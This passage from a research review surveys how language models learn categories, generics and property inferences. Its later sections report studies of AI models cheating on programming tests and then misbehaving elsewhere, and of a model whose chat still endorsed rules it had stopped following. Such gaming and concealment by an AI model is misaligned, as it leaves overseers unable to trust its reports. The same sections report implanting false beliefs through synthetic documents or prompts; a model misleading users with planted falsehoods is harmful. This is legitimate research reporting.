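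GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could answer questions, so they were given the same "because" statements as people. With prevalence held constant, GPT-3.5's ratings barely differed between the two sorts of property, while GPT-4's differed clearly. The correlation with people's ratings of individual statements was between 0.21 and 0.28 for the early models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a system can, in principle, learn the distinction from language alone. But the early models faced a harder test, cosine similarity, which measures how closely two things are associated and cannot express "because". Those models may have lacked the distinction, or the measure may have missed it, as it seems to miss much of what models have learned about typicality.

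The "language alone" part is also doubtful. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, but the training included images and people's ratings of its answers. The training text may also have included psychology papers that sort such statements into principled and statistical ones. GPT-4's success is a better objection to Prasada's further claim that an associative system can't represent the distinction, though he could reply that a network this complex does more than associate.

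### Newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* tests twelve models, including two recent ones that reason before they answer. All twelve got the same questions, which removes differences in method. The researchers took 84 statements that Prasada and colleagues had sorted into types in 2013, and asked each model to rate from −3 to +3 how characteristic each property was of its kind. Every model rated the principled types higher on average than the others.

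The hardest comparison was between statements like "ducks lay eggs" and statements like "cars have radios". Laying eggs is principled, although only some ducks do it. People judge the properties in the first group to be slightly less common (69 percent) than those in the second (74 percent), so a model that relied on prevalence would rate the two groups in the wrong order. The table shows how much higher each model rated the first group, after adjusting for the model's own estimates of prevalence.

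| Model | Difference in rating | Statistically reliable |
|---|---:|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | −0.23 | no |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.17 | no |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.24 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | yes |
| Mistral-7B | 1.97 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.16 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.12 | no |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.24 | no |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.41 | yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.49 | yes |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (reasoning) | 3.10 | yes |
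| Gemini-3.8-Flash (reasoning) | 3.41 | yes |

Size doesn't explain which models pass, since three of the small models do and Llama-3.1-70B does not. The two reasoning models are also the newest, so either fact could account for their large scores. Each group had only twelve statements. The question also explained the difference between a characteristic property and a common one, which makes this test easier than the "because they are airplanes" test. The results show that most of these models can apply the distinction when the question describes it.

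Whether they use it without being told is a separate matter. The same researchers asked the models how acceptable each generic was, and compared the answers with a formula that Ryu and colleagues had fitted to people's ratings in 2022:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

Acceptability and how strongly a property points to the kind are both scored from −3 to +3. For a property that 5 percent of a kind have, raising the second score from 0 to 2 lifts acceptability from −1.61 to 0.61. For one that 90 percent have, the same increase adds only about half a point. The models mostly showed the same pattern, though less clearly. In 43 of 48 analyses, the second score mattered less as the property became more common, but the effect was statistically reliable in only 14.

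Most models also accepted a generic more readily when the property was characteristic of the kind, even after accounting for prevalence and C. Like people, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed" even though they accepted that most Canadians are.

Some psychologists think people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" partly because malaria is alarming. Every model rated dangerous properties like this one as the most alarming, but this did not make the models more likely to accept the statements. The best predictor of acceptance was whether the model judged the statement to be factually accurate.

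To see whether these factors affect a model's judgment, the researchers altered the internal activity of the six smallest models. For each factor, they found a direction in the activity that tracked the model's ratings. They then swapped the positions of low-rated and high-rated statements along that direction, leaving everything else unchanged. The swap shifted acceptability by up to 1.8 points for factual accuracy, 0.4 for characteristic properties and 0.07 for alarming ones. So the distinction between characteristic and merely common properties does affect how the small models judge generics, but only slightly.

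### Which inferences models draw

In property induction, a model has to work out the answer because the property is new. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and 110 people on samples of the same pairs. Each argument had the form "robins have property P, therefore sparrows have property P", and both people and models picked the stronger argument in each pair. The pairs covered eleven patterns that Osherson and colleagues described in 1990.

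GPT-4's judgments matched people's on several of the patterns. They favored inferences between similar animals, inferences from typical members of a category, and conclusions about narrower categories. GPT-3.5 did poorly, and its judgments seemed to depend on superficial features such as which argument came first.

In another of the 1990 patterns, varied evidence supports a broad conclusion better than uniform evidence. Osherson and colleagues' theory explains this by coverage, its measure of how well the animals mentioned represent the category:

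coverage = average, over all members, of the similarity to the closest animal mentioned

Suppose the only mammals are hippos, rhinos, hamsters and mice. An animal's similarity to itself is 1. The similarity is 0.8 between hippos and rhinos and between hamsters and mice, and 0.2 for all other pairs. Hippos and hamsters together then have a coverage of (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.9 for mammals, compared with (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.6 for hippos and rhinos.

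GPT-4 preferred the varied evidence for conclusions about all mammals and all birds. The people in the same experiment did not, and for vehicles they leaned toward the less varied evidence. GPT-4's answers therefore fit the psychological theory better than the participants' did. It may have reasoned more carefully than them, or it may have learned the theory from its training text.

GPT-4 differed from people most when an extra fact should weaken an argument. People told that flies have a property think bees may have it too, but they become less confident about bees when told that orangutans also have it. Han and colleagues suggest that people treat the facts as testimony, assuming that a helpful speaker chose them. A speaker who wanted to tell them something about bees would be unlikely to mention orangutans, so they infer that the property probably isn't special to insects. GPT-4 treated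 the extra animal as more support, and this often appeared in its written reasoning. Han and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, so newer models may do better.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked whether a model that extends a property from dogs to corgis does so because corgis are dogs or because corgis are similar to dogs. People seem to use similarity. In 1998 Steven Sloman found that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that penguins are birds.

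Rodriguez and colleagues gave four models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Half of the 4,032 pairs were a category and one of its members. The rest were a category and an outsider, either similar to the category (birds and bees) or not (birds and cabinets). The models favoured "yes" for members and "no" for outsiders 79 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model and on how the researchers chose the outsiders. But they also favoured "yes" more strongly when the pair was more similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 when people judged the similarity.

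The researchers then looked for activity inside the models that represents whether one thing is a kind of another, and copied it from one question into another. If a model is asked whether robins are birds, and the copied activity comes from a question about whether orchids are birds, its answer should change from "yes" to "no". On a balanced set of pairs, the models gave the expected answer 80 to 85 percent of the time. On pairs where membership and similarity conflict, such as birds and bees, this fell to between 63 and 67 percent. The activity that represents category membership therefore also represents similarity.

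People's inferences are also graded, so this mixture doesn't show that the models lack the human category. Being less sure about penguins isn't a mistake either, since a generic about birds allows for exceptions. But Sloman did not test people on non-members such as bees, so these studies don't show whether people and models combine membership and similarity in the same way. Real category names also appear in text alongside their members, a problem that Sobotka and colleagues avoid by using invented groups.

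The wording of a statement affects models' generalisations too. In 2002 Gelman and colleagues found that children as young as four extend a property to a new bear most readily after hearing that "all bears" have it, less after "bears", and least after "some bears". Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, repeated the experiment with models that take both pictures and text. They first checked whether ten models could recognise the animals and answer simple questions about "all" and "some". Only two passed, both versions of Qwen3-VL, and the three wordings had the same order of effect on them as on the children.

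In the middle layers of the larger version, "every bear is daxable" produced activity similar to "all bears are daxable", and "a bear is daxable" grouped with "bears are daxable". So the model organises these sentences by how far they generalise, not just by their words. But the researchers did not alter this activity, so they don't know whether the model's answers depend on it.

### Overgeneralising from generics

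People sometimes turn a generic into a universal claim, and will agree that "all ducks lay eggs" although male ducks don't. Earlier studies found that models do something similar. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* examined this with a method from *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024). The method is to put "all", "most" or "some" in front of a generic and record which version makes the rest of the sentence most predictable. In each of the six small models, "all" did so more often than any other version, but the result also depended on how common the property was. "All" tended to make the sentence most predictable for the most common properties, and "some" for the rarest.

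This tendency affects how models summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was a generic, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One original text reported that a certain dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

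Twenty of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts had one, when written with and without an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The instruction worsened the results for every model in the table except Claude. None of the three Claude models in the study differed reliably from the original abstracts.

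Human experts had also summarised 100 full articles for a medical newsletter, *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of these articles as in the experts'. This is a smaller difference than "nearly five times as likely", Peters and Chin-Yee's description. If half of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, about 83 percent of the models' summaries would have them. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might exaggerate more. The study checked only whether the broad conclusions went beyond the original articles, not whether they were justified.

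The models could have picked up this habit from people, since scientists often describe findings from small samples in generics. But that doesn't explain why the models went further than the texts they were given. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that reinforcement learning from people's ratings is the cause, because raters may prefer confident answers. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4 was poor at judging how well a fact about one or two animals supports a conclusion about all mammals. They thought the same kind of training had the opposite effect here, making the model reluctant to go beyond established facts. Neither study tested its explanation.

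Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". The people and models rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was, using five-point scales.

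| Ratings of generics, compared with laypeople's | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

If the experts are the standard, the models erred in the same direction as laypeople, but by more. Generics may not be the cause, though. Compared with laypeople, researchers in both fields narrowed a conclusion's scope more when it was put in the past tense, while the models' ratings moved the other way. The models seem to have treated scientific conclusions as trustworthy regardless of wording.

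People and models differed more over what to write. When asked how to report a moderately strong result, 64 percent of people chose "this study suggests that" and 6 percent chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 percent of the time, often because it was clear and confident. DeepSeek mostly chose "suggests", as people did, so not all models prefer the generic.

Models can be more cautious than people when generalising about social groups. The twelve models in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* agreed that most engineers are male, but judged "engineers are male" to be inaccurate and too sweeping. People also reject such statements more than Ryu's formula predicts, but the models rejected them more strongly. A model may therefore overstate a drug trial's findings and still refuse a generalisation about engineers that the statistics would support.

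## Training experiments that control what the text says

A model that extends a property from robins to sparrows could have learned to do so from sentences that call them both birds, from thousands of sentences about nests and feathers, or from a textbook that discusses the same example. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by inventing categories, because they then write every sentence about them that the model sees.

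### Eight invented entities

Sobotka and colleagues arranged their eight invented entities in a tree with three levels of two-way branching. Each branching point has two properties, and an entity has the properties of all three branching points above it, six in total. It shares all six with its sibling, four with each of its two cousins, and two with each of the four entities on the other side of the tree. Each property is a made-up verb and adverb, such as "gruffles deakly".

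To test for property induction, the researchers gave one entity an extra property and withheld it from the sibling. For example, the text might include "bisder chubbles bragely" but never connect "bragely" with ruper, bisder's sibling. The six entities outside this pair each had an extra property too, with the same verb but a different adverb. The researchers then checked which adverb the model expected after "ruper chubbles":

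advantage = log p(sibling's adverb | ruper) − average of log p(another entity's adverb | ruper)

If the model gives "bragely" a probability of 0.08 and each of the other six adverbs 0.02, the advantage is log 4, or 1.39. An advantage of zero would mean the model does not favour the sibling's property.

The researchers took copies of models from two open families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, saved partway through training, and trained them for another 5,000 steps. Each batch had 28 passages of ordinary text and four about the invented entities. The facts appeared in 30 wordings. Ten of the twelve wordings in the test were new, so a model could not succeed just by completing a familiar sentence. An invented word can resemble a real one ("cokol" is close to the Czech word for falcon), so the researchers ran each experiment with three sets of invented words.

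The models favoured the sibling's property over the other entities' properties, though they gave a higher probability to facts they had been trained on. When the researchers left out the shared properties, the preference for the sibling's property disappeared, so the shared properties must have caused it.

This measure averages over cousins and more distant entities, so it shows only that the models paired up siblings. The evidence that they learned the rest of the tree comes from their embeddings, which were most similar for siblings, less similar for cousins and least similar for entities on opposite sides of the tree. A clustering program recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M, which it could not do before the models were trained on the invented facts. The program always builds a balanced tree, but there are 315 ways to place eight entities in one,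 so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. However, the published trees come from a single run of each model.

Models trained on more ordinary text before the invented facts showed a larger advantage. They may have been better at processing the new sentences, or they may have learned from human text a general tendency to extend properties among things that have a lot in common. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, models learn from text a way of using categories as well as the categories themselves.

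### Why larger models did worse

Larger models showed a smaller advantage when trained on the same invented facts. This held for Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for OLMo 2 at 7 billion parameters compared with 1 billion. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that a large model can memorise each fact separately before it has much need for the groups. The larger Pythia models did memorise the facts faster, and they were already behind on induction in the first 1,000 steps. However, each model kept the learning rate from its original training, so size may not have been the only difference between them.

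*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses invented grammars to show that memorisation can damage categories. One of the languages has 60 words in six groups of ten. Each sentence has one word from each of five groups in a fixed order, plus a word from the sixth group at the beginning or end. A model that has learned nothing about the language needs 6 log₂ 60, or 35.4 bits, to predict a sentence. A model that has learned the groups but memorised no particular sentence needs 6 log₂ 10 + 1, or 20.9 bits. If a model needs fewer than 20.9 bits for the sentences it was trained on, it must have memorised something about them.

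Models of all three sizes first approached 20.9 bits on both familiar and new sentences, so they learned the groups before they memorised much. The smallest model stayed near that figure. The two larger models then needed fewer bits for familiar sentences and more for new ones, and the largest model changed the most.

This supports the idea that memorisation competes with categories, but the timing differs from that in the Pythia models. In another of the invented languages, the largest model had formed the categories by about step 300 and the smallest by about step 550. The larger models lost their categories only after training on the same few sentences for a very long time, whereas the larger Pythia models were behind from the start. Wang and colleagues' models were also tiny and were never trained on ordinary text.

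In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. In one task, 100 tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to learn from examples how any two of them compare. The frequency of examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. When examples were rare, only the larger models learned the task. These models also did well on pairs they had never seen, so they had learned the order, not just the examples.

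Their explanation is that small models forget a rare task between one example and the next, because training on everything else overwrites it. In the simplified network that they analyse mathematically, the value of learning a feature is

u = π × λ

where π is how often the task occurs and λ is how much the feature helps with it. A network with room for N features ends up with the N most valuable ones. Suppose that 95 percent of the data belongs to a common task and 5 percent to a rare one, and that the features of each task have λ values of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features will never learn anything about the rare task, but one with room for five will learn its best feature.

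How often the facts appear may explain why the two studies disagree about model size. Sobotka and colleagues put the invented facts in every batch, so small models had no time to forget them. In trial runs with fewer repetitions, the models failed to learn even the facts themselves. Ordinary text mentions most things irregularly, and developers usually train larger models on more of it. The results from the invented tree therefore don't show that the largest models have the weakest grasp of human categories.

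### When two groupings conflict

People sometimes revise their categories, as they did when they stopped counting whales as fish. To test how such a revision affects models, Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one category tree and then on a second, which used the same names but separated those that had been siblings in the first. The models gradually stopped generalising by the first tree. They also learned the second tree less well than models that had never seen the first.

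The second tree may not have caused the first tree's influence to fade, since that also happens when models go back to ordinary text. The models learned the second tree less well, which is better evidence of a conflict because it suggests that some trace of the old grouping remained. But the comparison models had not learned any other tree beforehand. To show that the conflict itself caused the difficulty, the researchers would need to train models first on a tree about unrelated entities.

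A prompt can override the trained grouping without further training. In another experiment, the researchers trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B to group one entity with a second, then gave them a prompt whose facts grouped the first entity with a third. After the prompt had repeated these facts a few times, the models extended a new property to the third entity more readily than to the second. When the prompt did not contradict the training, the models used the trained groups to generalise properties that appeared only in the prompt.

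The trained grouping in this experiment came from brief training on invented words. Models learn the order of the weekdays from far more text, so that order should be harder to override. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B long lists of neighbouring days from a scrambled week. The model learned to predict neighbours in the new order. However, in its embeddings of the days, the two directions with the most variation still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled week appeared only in the next two.

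In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) instead stated the new order as a rule and examined a model's internal activity just before it answered. They compared how much this activity differed between two days with the number of steps between those days around the week. In Gemma-31B, a Google model, the correlation was 0.87 for the scrambled week and −0.03 for the ordinary one. When they replaced the activity for one day with the activity for a second day, the model gave the day that follows the second in the scrambled week, so its answers depended on this activity. They could also arrange the days as a tree by describing the tree in the prompt.

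These results are more consistent than they seem. David and Fomin also found the ordinary order of the days in the model's activity at the name of the day, and the scrambled order only later in the sentence. A large model therefore seems to keep the usual order while it works with another. Smaller models often failed to switch to the scrambled order, and one with 9 billion parameters kept to the ordinary week. The experiment tested an order rather than a category, but it shows that a model can have a human arrangement without relying on it for the problem at hand.

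### How the text expresses a category

Sobotka and colleagues varied the wording of their facts but never included an exception, or a circumstance in which a fact would not hold. People write about such things all the time. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, studied how they affect what a model learns about a category, using 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and "fast". They scored how strongly a model expects the feature by comparing it with the most likely next word:

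G = log p(feature) − log p(most likely word)

If the model gives "fast" a probability of 0.1 after "Airplanes are", and its most likely next word has a probability of 0.4, the score is −1.39. A model that understands the category should give "fast" a higher score for "airplanes with strong engines" than for "airplanes". The score for "red airplanes" should be about the same as for "airplanes", the score for "airplanes with broken engines" should be lower, and the score for "slow airplanes" should be the lowest. The researchers checked each neighbouring pair in this ranking.

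Larger Pythia and OLMo 3 models did better on one comparison and worse on another. In the smallest Pythia model, the plain sentence scored at least about as high as the one with an irrelevant detail for 71 percent of the pairs, and in two much larger ones it did so for 96 percent. But the share of pairs for which a strengthening detail raised the score fell from 82 percent to about 50. Models of every size usually scored the feature higher after a contradiction like "slow airplanes" than after a weakening detail like "broken engines". This comparison may be biased against the models, because "slow" and "fast" often occur together in text.

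The researchers then looked for an explanation in the training text. Models did slightly better on features when the text often described circumstances that strengthen them, and slightly worse when it mostly repeated the bare statement. For example, models did badly on "blueberries are rich in antioxidants", and 67 percent of the sampled passages about this pair simply stated the fact. But only two of the correlations were statistically reliable, and even the strongest, 0.21, would account for only about 4 percent of the variation between pairs.

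Mun and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly by training 68-million-parameter models from scratch on simple children's stories, mixed with stories about valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast. Some models got stories that just repeated "valins are poor", and others got stories about several named valins who were all poor, about a valin who was not poor, or about circumstances, such as a flood or a prize, that made valins poorer or richer. Two more models got all the types, either shuffled or ordered from simple to complex. The table shows how often the scores were in the expected order.

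| Stories about the invented categories | All four comparisons | Plain sentence against irrelevant detail |
|---|---:|---:|
| All types, shuffled | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| All types, simple to complex | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Circumstances | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Bare repetition | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Named individuals | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Exceptions | about 0.4 | 0.17 |

A strengthening detail, such as valins having no coins, raised the score 62 percent of the time in models trained on stories about circumstances, 29 percent in models trained on stories about named individuals, and 3 percent in models trained on bare repetition. Mun and colleagues conclude that repetition preserves the default belief that valins are poor but makes it inflexible, while exceptions largely erase the belief.

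Memorisation may explain both the 0.90 and the 3 percent. A model that has memorised the sentence "Valins are poor" will score it above any longer version, whether the added detail is irrelevant or strengthening. It would pass the comparison in the right-hand column even if it did not expect short valins to be poor. The bare repeated sentence has the same form as the generics about Zarpies, but the children who heard those generics had to apply them to new cases.

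"Erase" is also too strong a word for the effect of exceptions. The stories about exceptions never stated that valins are usually poor, so the models trained on them had no default to erase. A child, by contrast, normally hears that birds can fly before learning that penguins can't. The shuffled mixture, which contained both the rule and its exceptions, did best overall.

The researchers also removed the words "poor" and "fast" from all the other stories. A person who hears that pezzdens are fast already knows that a tailwind helps, but these models could learn this only from the added stories. Their failure with strengthening details may therefore reflect how little they had learned about speed and poverty more than the effect of repetition. The mixture had another advantage, since its models were trained once on each story in a larger set, while the others were trained four times on a smaller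 set. Its overall lead over bare repetition was only 0.04.

The models' stories illustrate the difference. Given the opening "Once upon a time, there was a valin", the model trained on bare repetition wrote about a valin who was poor and did not have many things. The model trained on all the types in order wrote about Nira, a valin with many toys and a big, shiny car.

### Larger and messier categories

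Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used a more realistic structure than a perfect tree of eight entities. It had 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones. They replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They wrote 2,200 short documents about these categories, and either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the documents or put a sample of them in its prompt.

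The model was better at inferring, for example, that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, when the documents were in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Both methods worked poorly when the documents gave only one fact about a category, the larger category it belongs to. A child who is told only that a whale is a mammal is in the same position. By contrast, each entity in the invented tree came with six shared properties. A model may therefore need many facts about a thing to generalise by category, whereas a person could do so from a single statement. The nonsense words may also have made the task harder than real words would have.

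The fine-tuned model improved when Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what follows from the documents and added these conclusions to the training text. People often state such conclusions in ordinary writing. They may write that a whale is a mammal and, a sentence later, that it feeds its young on milk. Real text may therefore teach categories better than the sparse documents in this experiment.

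Nava and Wyart's word counts showed that ordinary text also contains the kind of pattern the invented tree relies on, although individual word pairs vary a good deal around the trend. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or noisier tree to weaken their effect but not reverse it, though they have not tested this.

Real categories also differ from the invented ones in a way that more data would not change. An invented entity has one place in one tree, while a dog is a mammal, a pet and sometimes a guard. People choose among such groupings according to the property they are inferring, as they do with a robin's genes and its parasites. In the invented tree, every property spreads in the same way, so a model could pass the test perfectly without having learned from text which grouping to use for a given property.

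## Whether the categories survive later training and new domains

Sobotka and colleagues' invented categories faded within a few hundred training steps once their models went back to ordinary text. Real categories are more likely to last, because they appear throughout a model's first training and developers usually train it on much less text afterwards. But later training also has different aims, such as producing answers that people like, programs that run or moves that win games. A model might do this with fewer categories than people have, or with different ones.

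### Fewer versions of the same concept

People who share a word can have quite different ideas of what it refers to, as Marti and colleagues found for penguins. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether models show the same variety and whether they lose it in alignment training, in which developers train a model towards answers preferred by people or by another model standing in for them.

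They chose five pairs of open models with seven billion parameters each. One model in each pair had more alignment training than the other. To get something like a population from a single model, they either put a different text before each set of questions, such as a description of a person's age, home town and job, or made the model's choice of words more random.

In one task, each simulated person twice named the colour they most associated with a word, for 199 words such as "chalk" and "obligation". The score for a word is the average over people of

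|distance between one person's two colours − average distance between different people's colours| / √2

Suppose a person's two colours for "fame" are 20 units apart, while different people's colours are 45 apart. The score is 25/√2, or 17.7. If both distances are 45, the score is 0, because the answers vary widely but everyone seems to draw them from the same range. Real people average 15.8, and every model scored lower. Alignment training reduced the score by about another 0.5.

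The other task used Marti and colleagues' questions about which animals or politicians are more alike. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a population has more than one concept for a word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Only a few models reached the human level, and none of them had alignment training. Alignment training lowered the probability by 0.08 on average. The simulated people disagreed with each other at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements mostly didn't sort them into groups with different concepts.

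Both effects of alignment training are small, and much of the variety was missing even in models without it. Two of the models gave so many unusable colours that the researchers dropped them, so two of the five pairs could not be compared in that task. Larger models may behave differently.

A model that loses variety in this way still uses human categories. The models gave gold for "fame" and green for "jealousy", as one would expect from what people write, but they gave only one human association where people have several.

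### Facts installed by documents

Researchers can also test how firmly text fixes something in a model by writing the text themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, usually one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The invented documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and this variety helped the model apply the fact in new situations.

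The researchers then checked whether the model used the fact without being reminded of it. They asked it for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. They also told it that someone had just trained it on something false, and had another model argue with it for four turns. The model mostly held on to plausible falsehoods throughout these tests. When the researchers put the same facts in the prompt instead, the model used them in its work but often gave them up when challenged.

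Inside the model, the implanted facts looked much like real knowledge. The researchers trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones, and it classed most of the implanted facts as true. In a smaller model, a stricter probe trained on implanted facts still picked out most of the false ones, missing only the most plausible. But this probe may have been detecting something other than disbelief, because the invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe relied partly on features that respond to how normal a statement is.

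Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less secure. One model learned from its training documents that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. It used this false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, but implanting a category requires more changes. A model that learned to class whales as fish would also need different predictions about their breathing, milk and skeletons, or it would be left with contradictions. If plausibility matters for categories as it does for facts, the categories that people use throughout their writing should be very hard to remove, and a new one that cuts across them should stay brittle.

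Models can also learn a general tendency to believe what they are told. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of different facts, each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in the same place. Before this training, the model answered as if such a fact were true, without mentioning where it came from, 9 percent of the time. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65 percent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 percent.

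The new facts, which the model took from its prompt, held up less well against an insistent user than facts that a model had learned from its own set of documents. But models trained on thousands of documents about a single falsehood became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, while the model that took facts from its prompt kept most of that ability.

### What happens when training continues

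Slocum and colleagues did not test the effects of further training, the stage at which the invented categories had faded. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested these effects on rules of conduct in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models had to choose one of five trading ships for a voyage. Some models had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

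All the models then learned the task from 8,192 worked examples. In the ambiguous examples, the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so a model could learn either one. The table shows what GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, did after this training when the two motives conflicted.

| Documents about | Worked examples | Choices that fit the documents |
|---|---|---:|
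| The charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| The charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

Further training on only 164 examples undid most of the charter documents' effect. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter's clauses and endorsed them about as often as before, so anyone judging by its writing would have missed the change.

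Reinforcement learning also weakened the influence of the documents. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised rule-following by 34 percent when the model learned the task from worked examples, but by only 8 percent when it learned from rewards. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often used the charter to narrow down the ships, sometimes copying phrases from the documents, and then chose the most profitable one anyway.

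A motive is not a category, though, and the charter was new to these models. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied an association that a model already had. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests often start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny presume that the original training text linked cheating with other misconduct.

Researchers tried to break the link between cheating on tests and bad behaviour elsewhere by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a helpful way to expose flaws. Afterwards the model described cheating favourably, even when someone argued against it. But when it was taught to cheat through reinforcement learning, its behaviour in other situations got worse, and by more than that of a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

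A link the model did not already have was easier to install. Another set of documents described cheating models as ones that judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents judged actions by their consequences more often. The documents therefore affected what the model learned later but did not override what it had learned from the original text.

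This is fairly good evidence that a model can rely on a human category. The model seems to have grouped cheating with other wrongdoing, as people do, and to have generalised across that group even though it was rewarded only for programming. But the evidence comes from one model and one set of programming tasks. Jose and Stastny also suspect that their documents strengthened the link they were meant to break, and much longer training might have had a different effect.

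### A learner that read nothing

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human text or human games. Any categories it shares with chess players therefore did not come from their games or writing.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, as they report in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They took concepts that people had written into other chess programs, such as king safety and how freely the pieces can move, and tried to predict each one from AlphaZero's internal activity. For many concepts this worked better than predicting from the raw position, so the network must have computed something relevant. A second AlphaZero, trained separately, developed the concepts in a very similar way.

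The rules of chess define the pieces but not the idea of a safe king, so AlphaZero, which learned without text, really did converge with people on that idea. However, the predictions were incomplete, which suggests that AlphaZero's concepts differ slightly from the human ones. The method also could not have found a concept that no chess player had thought of.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores possible continuations and prefers some to others. They looked for a direction in the network's activity along which the preferred continuation scores higher than the rejected ones at every step, and they favoured directions that use few of the network's numbers. For example, if the activity is (4, 1, 2) for a preferred position and (1, 1, 2) for a rejected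 one, the method would use only the first number, because the other two are the same in both positions.

The researchers discarded most of the directions they found. They first trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each candidate concept, and kept the concept only if that version then made better choices in new positions. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because activity from human games could account for them about as well as activity from AlphaZero's own games. About 17 of every thousand candidates would remain.

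Four of the world's strongest grandmasters tried to learn some of these concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred in them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles at each stage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
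| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

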